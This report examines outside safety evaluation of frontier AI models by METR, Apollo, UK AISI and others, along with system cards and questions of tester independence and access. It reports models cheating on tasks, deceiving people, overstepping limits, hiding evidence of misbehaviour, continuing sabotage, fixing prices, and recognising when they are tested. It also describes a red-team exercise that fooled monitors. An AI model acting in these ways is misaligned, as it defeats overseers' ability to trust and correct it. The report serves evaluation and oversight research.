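### Reasoning traces and the assurance checklist

Evaluators can learn a good deal from non-public information without seeing a model's internals. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used the model's reasoning traces and OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist".

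According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the organization had an AI system read the traces, and this review also found many cases of cheating. Scores alone can't show whether a model is underperforming on purpose, because a model that fails deliberately gives the same wrong answer as one that can't do the task.

This kind of review depends on the traces being a reasonable guide to what the model is doing. That summer METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model had to reason through a clue to use it, the written reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the clue had been used. The result is encouraging for detecting complicated schemes, which need a lot of reasoning, but less so for simple ones.

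An evaluator also can't tell from reading more traces whether a developer trained its model to write reasoning that looks harmless. If it had, the traces would look fine whatever the model was doing. Only the developer knows how it trained the model, so the evaluator has to ask. OpenAI's checklist answers raised METR's confidence in the monitoring results as well as in the measured abilities.

The public can't see exactly what OpenAI promised. Sato wrote that METR had removed details and specific wording of the checklist from its published report, along with some longer extracts from the reasoning. He added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

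Such assurances are easy for a developer to give, because a yes-or-no answer reveals almost nothing a competitor could use. Charnock and colleagues mention one in which OpenAI told METR that its findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR had no independent way to confirm this, so the assurance was only as reliable as OpenAI's honesty and the care its staff took in answering. A specific written answer is still better than silence, because a false one could seriously embarrass the company if it came out.

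### METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report

In late 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each company periodically instead of one model at a time. It ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

The reason for the change is that a company may use a powerful model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, or may never release it. A test before launch comes too late to catch harm from that use. METR therefore asked whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

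Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. METR also received non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, the model access was still black-box. The information went well beyond what most evaluators receive, and some of it, such as how a company monitors its own agents, isn't about the model.

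METR organised the evidence like a criminal investigation, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) lists what went into each:

- For means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own systems) and companies' accounts of how they used agents. The agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
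- For motive, it studied incidents from public reports, its own tests and private reports by the companies. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
- For opportunity, it examined the companies' monitoring, which caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

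METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It didn't think they could make one that would survive a determined effort by the company to shut it down, but it expected such a deployment to become more plausible within months.

The companies' information mattered most for judging whether monitoring could work. METR used details they provided about their models' architecture to conclude that the most capable ones couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. An evaluator with only API access would have had to guess at both points. If both hold, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching a complicated plan.

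METR also drew on a separate exercise at Anthropic. According to METR, one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR judged that current models would find the same attacks very hard, because they have to do their hard thinking in text that monitors can read.

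METR says this breadth let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It set out the pilot's other caveats in a footnote. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise their own information. METR flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Participants could also withdraw without public notice before approving the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions.

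The pilot wasn't tied to a product launch, so its findings don't belong to any one system card. A reader who looks only at system cards could miss the most extensive outside assessment a company had that year. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

METR's conclusions depend heavily on models revealing their plans in their written reasoning. Apollo Research thinks evaluators will soon need more than that reasoning. Its 2026 paper with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, argues that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result.

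In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the model voiced at least moderate suspicion that it was in an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. In one test, Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50% on purpose, and it still got 99.6% of the answers right. But it voiced the same suspicion in 52% of those samples, and in none when Apollo ran the questions without the incentive. The high score may therefore reflect either honesty or the model's recognition that it was being tested.

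A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When Apollo removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate of covert actions (hiding or misrepresenting something important) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When Apollo inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access couldn't run this experiment because it can't edit the model's reasoning.

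A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so reading its reasoning isn't always enough. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model mentioned it. When Anthropic "steered" the model by altering its activations as it ran, to suppress its sense of being in a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

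Apollo makes three recommendations:

1. Give outside evaluators, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, the ability to train the model further, versions with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools, and the activations.
2. If the company's staff steer a model to make it less aware of tests, let outside evaluators do so too.
3. More generally, give outsiders access equivalent to that of the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

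These demands are more modest than the term "white-box" suggests. Apollo doesn't ask for a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that would let someone run the model elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues would class further training on the evaluator's own data and a limited view of activations as grey-box access.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. The o3 experiment involved a single model, and editing a model's reasoning might change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. Signals in the activations can be hard to interpret, so a detector may raise false alarms or miss real cases. Apollo also does this kind of testing and has an interest in getting more access. The third recommendation is still difficult to argue with, because if Anthropic's staff needed steering to find out how its model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, an outsider without steering can't properly check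 their answer.

### The security objections

Developers object mainly that deeper access exposes more information to theft. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that next-word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and that activations and training signals could help reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator given a helpful-only version could also misuse it or let it reach someone who would.

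Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert examined these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. They held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all. Their paper covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government testers.

Hurel and colleagues rate different kinds of model access by type of risk. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous, rating it "high" for tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, turning it to harmful use and letting an intruder stay connected. Reading the internals rates "high" for theft and accidental leaks. Even ordinary questions and answers rate "high" for jailbreaks and "medium" for theft, because someone can train a copycat model on the answers. They conclude that no access is free of risk, and that developers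 should match the protection to the threat instead of imposing a blanket restriction.

RUSI's ratings are expert judgments, which it calls indicative, and few of the incidents it describes involved evaluators. The closest case is Meta's LLaMA. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and all of it ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against handing over copies of a model, but a much weaker one against letting an evaluator read activations through an API while the weights stay on the developer's computers. RUSI's ratings put reading weights and reading activations in the same category, so they probably overstate the theft risk of the access Apollo wants.

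The paper's recommended protections combine technology, working practices and contract terms:

- Against theft, the developer can keep the weights in secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer that even its operator can't look into, and block the export of data. Both sides can log and review sessions, and agree to destroy data afterwards.
- To stop others from reconstructing its methods, the developer can limit each connection to the agreed task and each evaluator to the information it needs.
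- To keep jailbreaks and dangerous findings from spreading, the two sides can limit the time for red teaming and agree how to disclose results. Evaluators would have to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a set number of hours, and would get legal protection for research in good faith.
- Against stolen or forgotten accounts, the developer can require hardware security keys and make access expire automatically.

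Hurel and colleagues assign nearly all the technical work to the developer and most of the procedures and contract terms to both sides. This supports the complaint that deeper access takes up scarce staff time. Some of the technology is also awkward to use. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale. For a test starting next week, a supervised room at the developer's office may be more realistic than either.

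The AI Security Institute published an incident report on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during its own cyber testing, so even a well-funded evaluator can lose control of a test. That is a reason to inspect an evaluator's security before trusting it with a helpful-only model. The risk isn't specific to white-box access, since agents can also misbehave when testers have only black-box access.

### What system cards report about version and access

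OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card is more detailed than most, but its gaps are typical. OpenAI describes the version of the model used by four of the five named outside testers, but not the version used by Irregular. It says that SecureBio tested the model without the biological filters, and that the two government institutes had checkpoints that were less likely to refuse requests.

OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the five testers could read the raw chain of thought. Apollo must have seen some of the model's reasoning, since it counted how often the model wrote that it might be in a test, but Apollo might have seen either the raw text or a summary. OpenAI also doesn't say whether any tester could train the model further or see next-word probabilities, or which internal test results it shared. It isn't safe to assume that a tester had any of these unless the developer or the tester confirms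 it.

Other developers often provide less detail. xAI's sentence about third-party testing of Grok 4 doesn't identify a version. Anthropic described UK AISI's copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an early snapshot, so readers at least know that the released model may differ.

Evaluators' own reports are usually a better source on access, because testers need to explain what their results are based on. METR (2026), for instance, opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by listing what it had access to, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's updated answers to its questionnaire.

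## Judging how independent the testing was

METR had unusually good access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it couldn't publish its findings until OpenAI's communications and legal teams had approved the text. An evaluator can read a model's raw chain of thought and still need the developer's permission to describe it, so independence has to be judged separately from access. In a system card, "external" means only that the tester works for another organisation, which may be one of the developer's paid suppliers or investors.

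### Six checks

The last column of this table is a rough judgement about documents that the large American developers and their testers published in 2025 and 2026.

| Check | Where to look | How often the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tester? | The developer's safety framework, or the card's general section on external testing | Often. The developer usually chose, but seldom explains why |
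| Who paid? | The tester's own funding page | Nearly always missing from cards. Nonprofits tend to publish it |
| Who set the scope? | The opening of the tester's report, or the card's introduction to the results | Often |
| Who could stop publication? | A note on independence in the tester's report | Nearly always missing from cards |
| Who wrote the text? | Phrases such as "they shared with us these conclusions" | Seldom. Without such a phrase, assume the developer wrote it |
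| Did anyone have to act on the result? | The developer's framework, and any account of fixes and retests | Usually |

A developer that chooses its testers can also decide not to use any. The industry body Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a process in which a company's own teams assess both the model's abilities and its safeguards. Outsiders confirm or supplement that work "where appropriate", and the company decides when that is the case.

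The public may also have no way to find out whether a developer approached a tester and then changed its mind. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing and when, and they discuss it by codename. METR has good reasons for this, but the public sees only the evaluations that are published.

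The scope of external testing can vary within a single card. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it gave the model to UK AISI for open-ended testing of misaligned behaviour "at their discretion". For the same card, Gray Swan ran a fixed benchmark on which Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases. Both count as external testing, but only UK AISI was free to look for something Anthropic hadn't thought of.

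Developers usually give their weakest answers on the last check, whether the results had any effect. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic (2026) says that external evaluators' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions. That would be true even if Anthropic had read every result and changed nothing. It is better evidence when a developer describes a specific change, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI broke them. Even then, nobody could make OpenAI wait for a successful retest.

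### Where the testers' money comes from

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Its website says it is funded by donations and can't accept any from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of about $71 million on those terms in the six months to August 2026. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

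METR benefits from the companies' free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering, and a company could withdraw them. METR depends more on the companies for access, because it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets it.

Government testers also depend on developers for access. Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, so neither needs a developer's money, but both rely on voluntary agreements, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release. UK AISI also helps fund METR, so when a card names both, their assessments are independent of the developer but not entirely independent of each other.

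Some organisations have mixed sources of income. Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations, but its *Support us* page says that it also receives funding from large AI companies, including Google, and from government agencies. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5, built its virology question set with support from an industry-backed fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The companies therefore helped to pay for a test that they now use on their own models, though this doesn't make the questions any easier.

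Commercial testers need customers, and AI developers are the obvious ones. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic calls Gray Swan an "external research partner" and reports using Shade, Gray Swan's attack software. It doesn't say what it paid for the partnership or the software. A paid tester can do honest work, and its reputation suffers if it misses something that attackers soon find. But a firm that hopes for a contract on the next model has a reason to keep its client happy, especially when wording a bad result.

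Commercial testing can also let the developer control who sees the results. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes a voluntary test whose results developers could share with a network of government institutes "if desired", so a developer with a poor score might choose not to share it.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, one of GPT-5's outside testers, shouldn't count as a third party, because Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and gains when the models sell. The team was large and probably found problems that smaller ones missed, but it is closer to an internal team than to METR. It would struggle to meet the EU Code's condition that an evaluator not depend financially on the company.

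Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start, because philanthropy is too unpredictable to support enough assessors. No single company could then punish a tester by taking its business elsewhere. But the forum belongs to the industry, so the fund would need people from outside the industry to award the grants.

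### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its summary of this evaluation on 26 June 2026 and addressed independence first. It had worked under "a standard NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). OpenAI had shared sensitive information, so it required review and approval of the post.

METR wrote in a footnote that it and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not approve conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It was free to publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public.

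The contract gave OpenAI more power than the understanding did. METR acknowledged that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR wrote that, for this reason, nobody should treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight or as accountability the public can rely on METR to provide. METR had taken a similar position on GPT-5, when METR employee Sato defended company review as reasonable for a public report not meant as formal oversight.

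Few testers disclose as much about their own constraints as METR does here. A reader who trusts METR can accept that OpenAI didn't interfere this time. But the note can't show whether OpenAI would have kept to their informal understanding if METR's conclusion had threatened the launch.

#### What METR received and what it could measure

OpenAI gave METR the final and "railfree" versions, the raw chain of thought, the questionnaire answers, and a guide to setting up its Codex software for outside assessors. Judged by the earlier checks of version and access, this evaluation is among the best documented of 2026.

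METR still couldn't produce a capability estimate that it trusted. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

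| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of the three figures robust. The highest is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating left no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval for the middle figure runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Counting cheating as failure gives the cleanest number, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

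METR nevertheless concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The conclusion may well be right, since signs of a model far ahead of its rivals would probably have appeared elsewhere. But because its own measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so part of the replacement evidence came from the developer.

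METR's view of the model's behaviour also depended on what OpenAI chose to reveal. OpenAI shared internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. This partly reassured METR, which reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this fairly open misbehaviour, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

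That reasoning assumes OpenAI caught most of the important incidents and passed them on. METR said no traditional pre-release test could establish whether models are getting better at evading the monitors, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Limited access therefore also limits independence, since even an outsider who can question the model freely has to rely on the company's records of internal incidents.

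### A developer's summary and an evaluator's report

In the executive summary of its Mythos 5 card, Anthropic wrote that METR's external testing "was consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research. The summary leaves out much of the detail in the card's full account of the testing, which runs about a page. METR doesn't include Mythos 5 in its own list of evaluation reports, so the public has only Anthropic's account of what METR found.

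An external review described as "consistent with" a developer's conclusions may still contain considerable disagreement. For example, in a published review from March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but found weak reasoning in several places. Its main objection was that Anthropic's alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. METR had also seen some minor misbehaviour that the assessment missed, and suspected there was more. A developer could accurately summarise this review as "METR agreed with our conclusion" without mentioning the objection.

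METR has also published criticism of Anthropic's risk assessment. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

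METR publicly criticized a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report even though Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review, so a confidential relationship doesn't always prevent public criticism. METR still reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next Risk Report in November. It couldn't make Anthropic rewrite the February version, but anyone could read the objection and ask for an answer.

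A developer can print the evaluator's own text inside the card, which falls between paraphrasing the findings and leaving the evaluator to publish them. Anthropic printed UK AISI's text this way for its findings on Mythos 5. The institute chose the words, but Anthropic decided where to put them and what to write about them elsewhere.

### The adverse finding in the Mythos 5 card

Anthropic's card of 9 June 2026 covers two configurations of one model. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. (They work in its Centre for AI Security and Safety, or CAISS, which has nothing to do with the American CAISI.)

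Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that UK AISI found the model "about seven times more likely to compromise safety research tasks" than older versions. The analysis accuses Anthropic of disclosing this and other declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and calls this the clearest sign that the company presented the model more favourably than the evidence allowed.

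#### What UK AISI found

UK AISI gave Mythos 5 the role of a research agent inside an AI company and tested whether it would sabotage safety research. The model never did when it started a task normally. The institute then used prefilling, in which the tester writes a history of actions the model supposedly took and lets the model continue from there. The invented history showed the model already sabotaging the work.

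According to UK AISI's text in Anthropic's card, Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. "Seven times" is therefore correct only for the comparison with Mythos Preview.

But Simula's summary omits the prefilling, so it suggests that Mythos 5 is much more inclined to sabotage research than its predecessors, even though UK AISI saw no unprompted sabotage. Simula also describes the finding as the model working against attempts to test its own behaviour, whereas UK AISI examined research that the model was supposed to help with.

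UK AISI still considered the increase "noteworthy". A model might drift into misbehaviour through a misunderstanding or a series of small steps, and a model that tends to continue is more dangerous than one that stops. A single misbehaving copy might also spread the behaviour to others. UK AISI was uncertain how much this mattered in practice, since the model may never encounter such a history in real use, and every model could distinguish the institute's tests from real work when asked.

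Some of the institute's results were favourable. Mythos 5 partially refused to help with safety research in 7.2% of cases, about half the rate of Mythos Preview, and never refused outright.

#### Where Anthropic put it

The executive summary omits the finding. Nearly 100 pages later, in its key findings on alignment, Anthropic wrote that the model was "somewhat more vulnerable" than other recent Claude models to prefilling. It noted that UK AISI had seen the same tendency, "though we do not find it fully novel or actively dangerous". The figures are in UK AISI's own text, about 30 pages after that.

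"Somewhat" is a weak word for a rise from 2% to 14%, even if Anthropic meant it to cover its own tests as well. Anthropic's choice of outside results for the executive summary is harder to defend. Anthropic named METR and Gray Swan, both with favourable results, and left out UK AISI and Andon Labs, which each reported something worse than before.

Andon Labs tested Fable 5 in a simulated vending-machine business and found a partial decline in alignment from Opus 4.8. When it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. It described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but went ahead with it.

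The Gray Swan result in the executive summary also needs context. Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a fixed collection of prompt injections, which succeeded 4.8% of the time within 100 attempts. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic warned that fixed collections can give "a false sense of security". When Anthropic used Gray Swan's adaptive software, which learns from its failures, Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 but slightly worse than Mythos Preview. In web browsers, with the safeguards then in use, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 6.5% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had developed and planned to deploy new safeguards that stopped all of these attacks, but the executive summary doesn't mention this weakness or the new safeguards.

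Other parts of Simula's complaint are weaker. Simula lists a decline in handling self-harm among the regressions, but Anthropic disclosed that decline in the executive summary. Simula also found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with others.

Simula is right about the emphasis but wrong, or at least careless, about the finding. Anthropic published the institute's full criticism, including the figures and the reasons for concern, which few developers do. But the opening pages alone give a better impression of the outside testing than the testers' results support.

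The card contains another review that a reader might mistake for an outside check. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The resulting statement described the section as fair and said it presented UK AISI's findings in full. The section did present them in full, but the review didn't cover the executive summary. Anthropic thought the statement was slightly too favorable. The review fails nearly all of the six checks because the reviewer was an earlier Anthropic model working from a prompt Anthropic wrote.

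### AEF-1 and the proposal for frontier AI auditing

Evaluators have begun to write standards for their own working conditions. One of these, AEF-1, covers independence, access and transparency, and gives the same figure for testing time as the EU Code. It shares its initials with the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations that planned to release a standard at its launch, according to Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*. METR says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to AEF-1.

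It makes sense to consider the three subjects together because a developer can satisfy one while neglecting the others. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol had strong access and candid disclosure but weak formal independence. A tester that funds its own work and publishes what it likes, but can only use the public product, has strong independence but weak access. If a developer claims that an evaluation met AEF-1, readers should still look for details on all three.

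In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system much closer to financial auditing. Private auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would examine the whole company instead of one model at a time. They write that developers can currently exert substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, usually under contracts that are not public.

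The proposal has an answer to most of the six checks:

- Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditors and developers.
- Auditors would choose their own measures and widen the scope if they found a problem.
- Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.
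- The public might get a summarised or redacted report, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would get all of it.

Payment is the least settled part, and the paper calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. It also calls for a body that would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

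Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4. (These are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3 that Charnock and colleagues proposed.) At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by it. The paper treats AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

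That last admission suggests that audits won't settle the question soon, since even the best auditor in 2027 would have to take some of a developer's statements on trust, though fewer than METR does. It is also unclear whether the auditors companies promised under the White House accord will do this kind of work. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would be natural candidates for the new work, although according to the paper, contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

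### The reply from informal cooperation

METR supports its looser arrangement with OpenAI because it wants to work out what a good outside evaluation should contain, and how to run one, "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". A company's lawyers will hesitate to share incident reports or raw reasoning with someone who has an unconditional right to publish, but the company may share them quickly if it can review the text before publication.

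The record since 2025 gives this argument some support. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic let METR compare the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, so METR could see what the public would not. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outsiders spend three weeks attacking their internal monitoring systems. No American law required any of this, and Illinois's mandatory audits don't begin until 2028.

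Developers also have reason to be cautious about what they share with outside evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive.

A developer can withdraw informal access as easily as it gave it, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, as METR acknowledged about its pilot risk report. If a company did block a conclusion, the agreement might also prevent the evaluator from disclosing this, and the public would see either a milder report or none.

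Informal cooperation helps evaluators learn how to evaluate a developer, but it is a poor basis for assuring the public that the developer has been evaluated. OpenAI and METR could easily close some of this gap. They already agree informally that review covers only confidential information, and they could write that into the contract, along with a right for METR to state publicly that OpenAI had withheld a conclusion. This would not expose anything OpenAI says it wants to keep secret, and readers would no longer have to rely on OpenAI's restraint.

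## What evaluators said when time or access was too limited

Several evaluators have said publicly that they could not reach a firm conclusion because they had too little time or the wrong version of the model, even though they need the developer's goodwill to test its next one. Most of these statements are a sentence or two long.

| Date | Tester and model | Limitation | What the tester would not conclude | Caveat in the developer's document? |
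|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | METR, GPT-4.5 | Seven days with an earlier checkpoint | Anything beyond "limited safety assurances" | Yes, as a limit of testing fully trained models |
| April 2025 | METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Most of the work done in one week | Anything beyond a preliminary finding | METR's report came out after the launch |
| April 2025 | METR, o3 and o4-mini | A "relatively short time" and simple scaffolds | That its scores were the best the models could do | The 15 days, but not the caveat |
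| February 2026 | Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4.6 | No time to develop new experiments | Anything in a formal assessment | Yes |
| April 2026 | UK AISI, GPT-5.5 | A misconfigured copy of the updated safeguards | That the updated safeguards worked | Yes |

### METR on GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, METR had an earlier checkpoint for seven days. It ran "quick experiments" with a scaffold optimised for o1 and estimated that GPT-4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 30 minutes. OpenAI also shared some internal results with METR and helped it interpret them. METR's own results were in line with OpenAI's and put GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1.

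In its passage on METR, OpenAI wrote that tests of a fully trained model "only allow third parties to make limited safety assurances". It said stronger assurances might require testing during development, testing for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and allowing for abilities the testers had failed to draw out. OpenAI also disclosed that METR had seven days, but it didn't attribute the limited assurances to the short time. By its account, METR would have faced the same limit after a month with the finished model.

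METR's short testing window probably did little harm in this case. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's autonomy as low risk, and the model scored below o1 on most of the company's tests for dangerous abilities. METR would have had to underestimate the model badly to miss a serious danger. OpenAI's internal results also gave some reassurance, although a model that underperformed on purpose could have done so in both OpenAI's and METR's tests.

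Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month. METR wrote that "most of the work reported here was conducted in a single week", as miclchen quotes it. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it had "failed to find significant evidence for a dangerous level of autonomous capabilities", according to an extract on the news aggregator PulseAugur. That is a weaker claim than saying the model had no such capabilities.

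METR dates that report 4 April, more than a month after the launch, so early users couldn't have read its caveat. METR's report on GPT-4o came almost three months after that model's release.

### The Financial Times report

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). One current tester called the shorter testing time "reckless" and said it was a time to be more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

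The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two further criticisms from the newspaper. OpenAI had promised to test whether someone could make its models more dangerous by training them further, for instance to help with biological weapons. Such tests need custom data and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, weaker models. Its safety report for o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o. A former technical employee also said it was bad practice to test checkpoints that OpenAI would go on developing.

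OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required the extra training, and that it followed best practices and documented them transparently.

The most widely repeated comparison in the coverage was between a few days of testing for o3 and six months for GPT-4. This exaggerates the change because it compares the length of GPT-4's whole testing programme with the time individual testers had for o3. METR had two to three weeks and was probably among the testers given more time. It published its o3 report on 16 April, five days after Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) covered the story.

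OpenAI's reply didn't fully answer the complaint. Automation is most useful for tests that already exist, and much less useful for the custom training and expert work that OpenAI had reportedly stopped doing on new models. OpenAI's claim that its documentation is transparent also seems overstated, since the o3 card omitted how long most of the outside testers had.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

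Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on Thursday 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight business days before the launch. Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that, according to miclchen.

Apollo, which tests for scheming, could not get meaningful results because the model was too aware of being tested, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. Anthropic reported in the system card that Apollo therefore "decided to not provide any formal assessment" of the model at that stage.

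Apollo gave no formal verdict on Opus 4.6, though it had been able to reach one on GPT-4.5 a year earlier. It ran six evaluations on GPT-4.5, giving the model instructions such as "pursue your goal at all costs" and creating situations where scheming was the best way to obey. GPT-4.5 scored higher for scheming than GPT-4o and lower than o1, so Apollo judged it less risky than o1.

The missing assessment from Apollo isn't evidence for or against Opus 4.6, and it doesn't mean that Apollo caught the model scheming.

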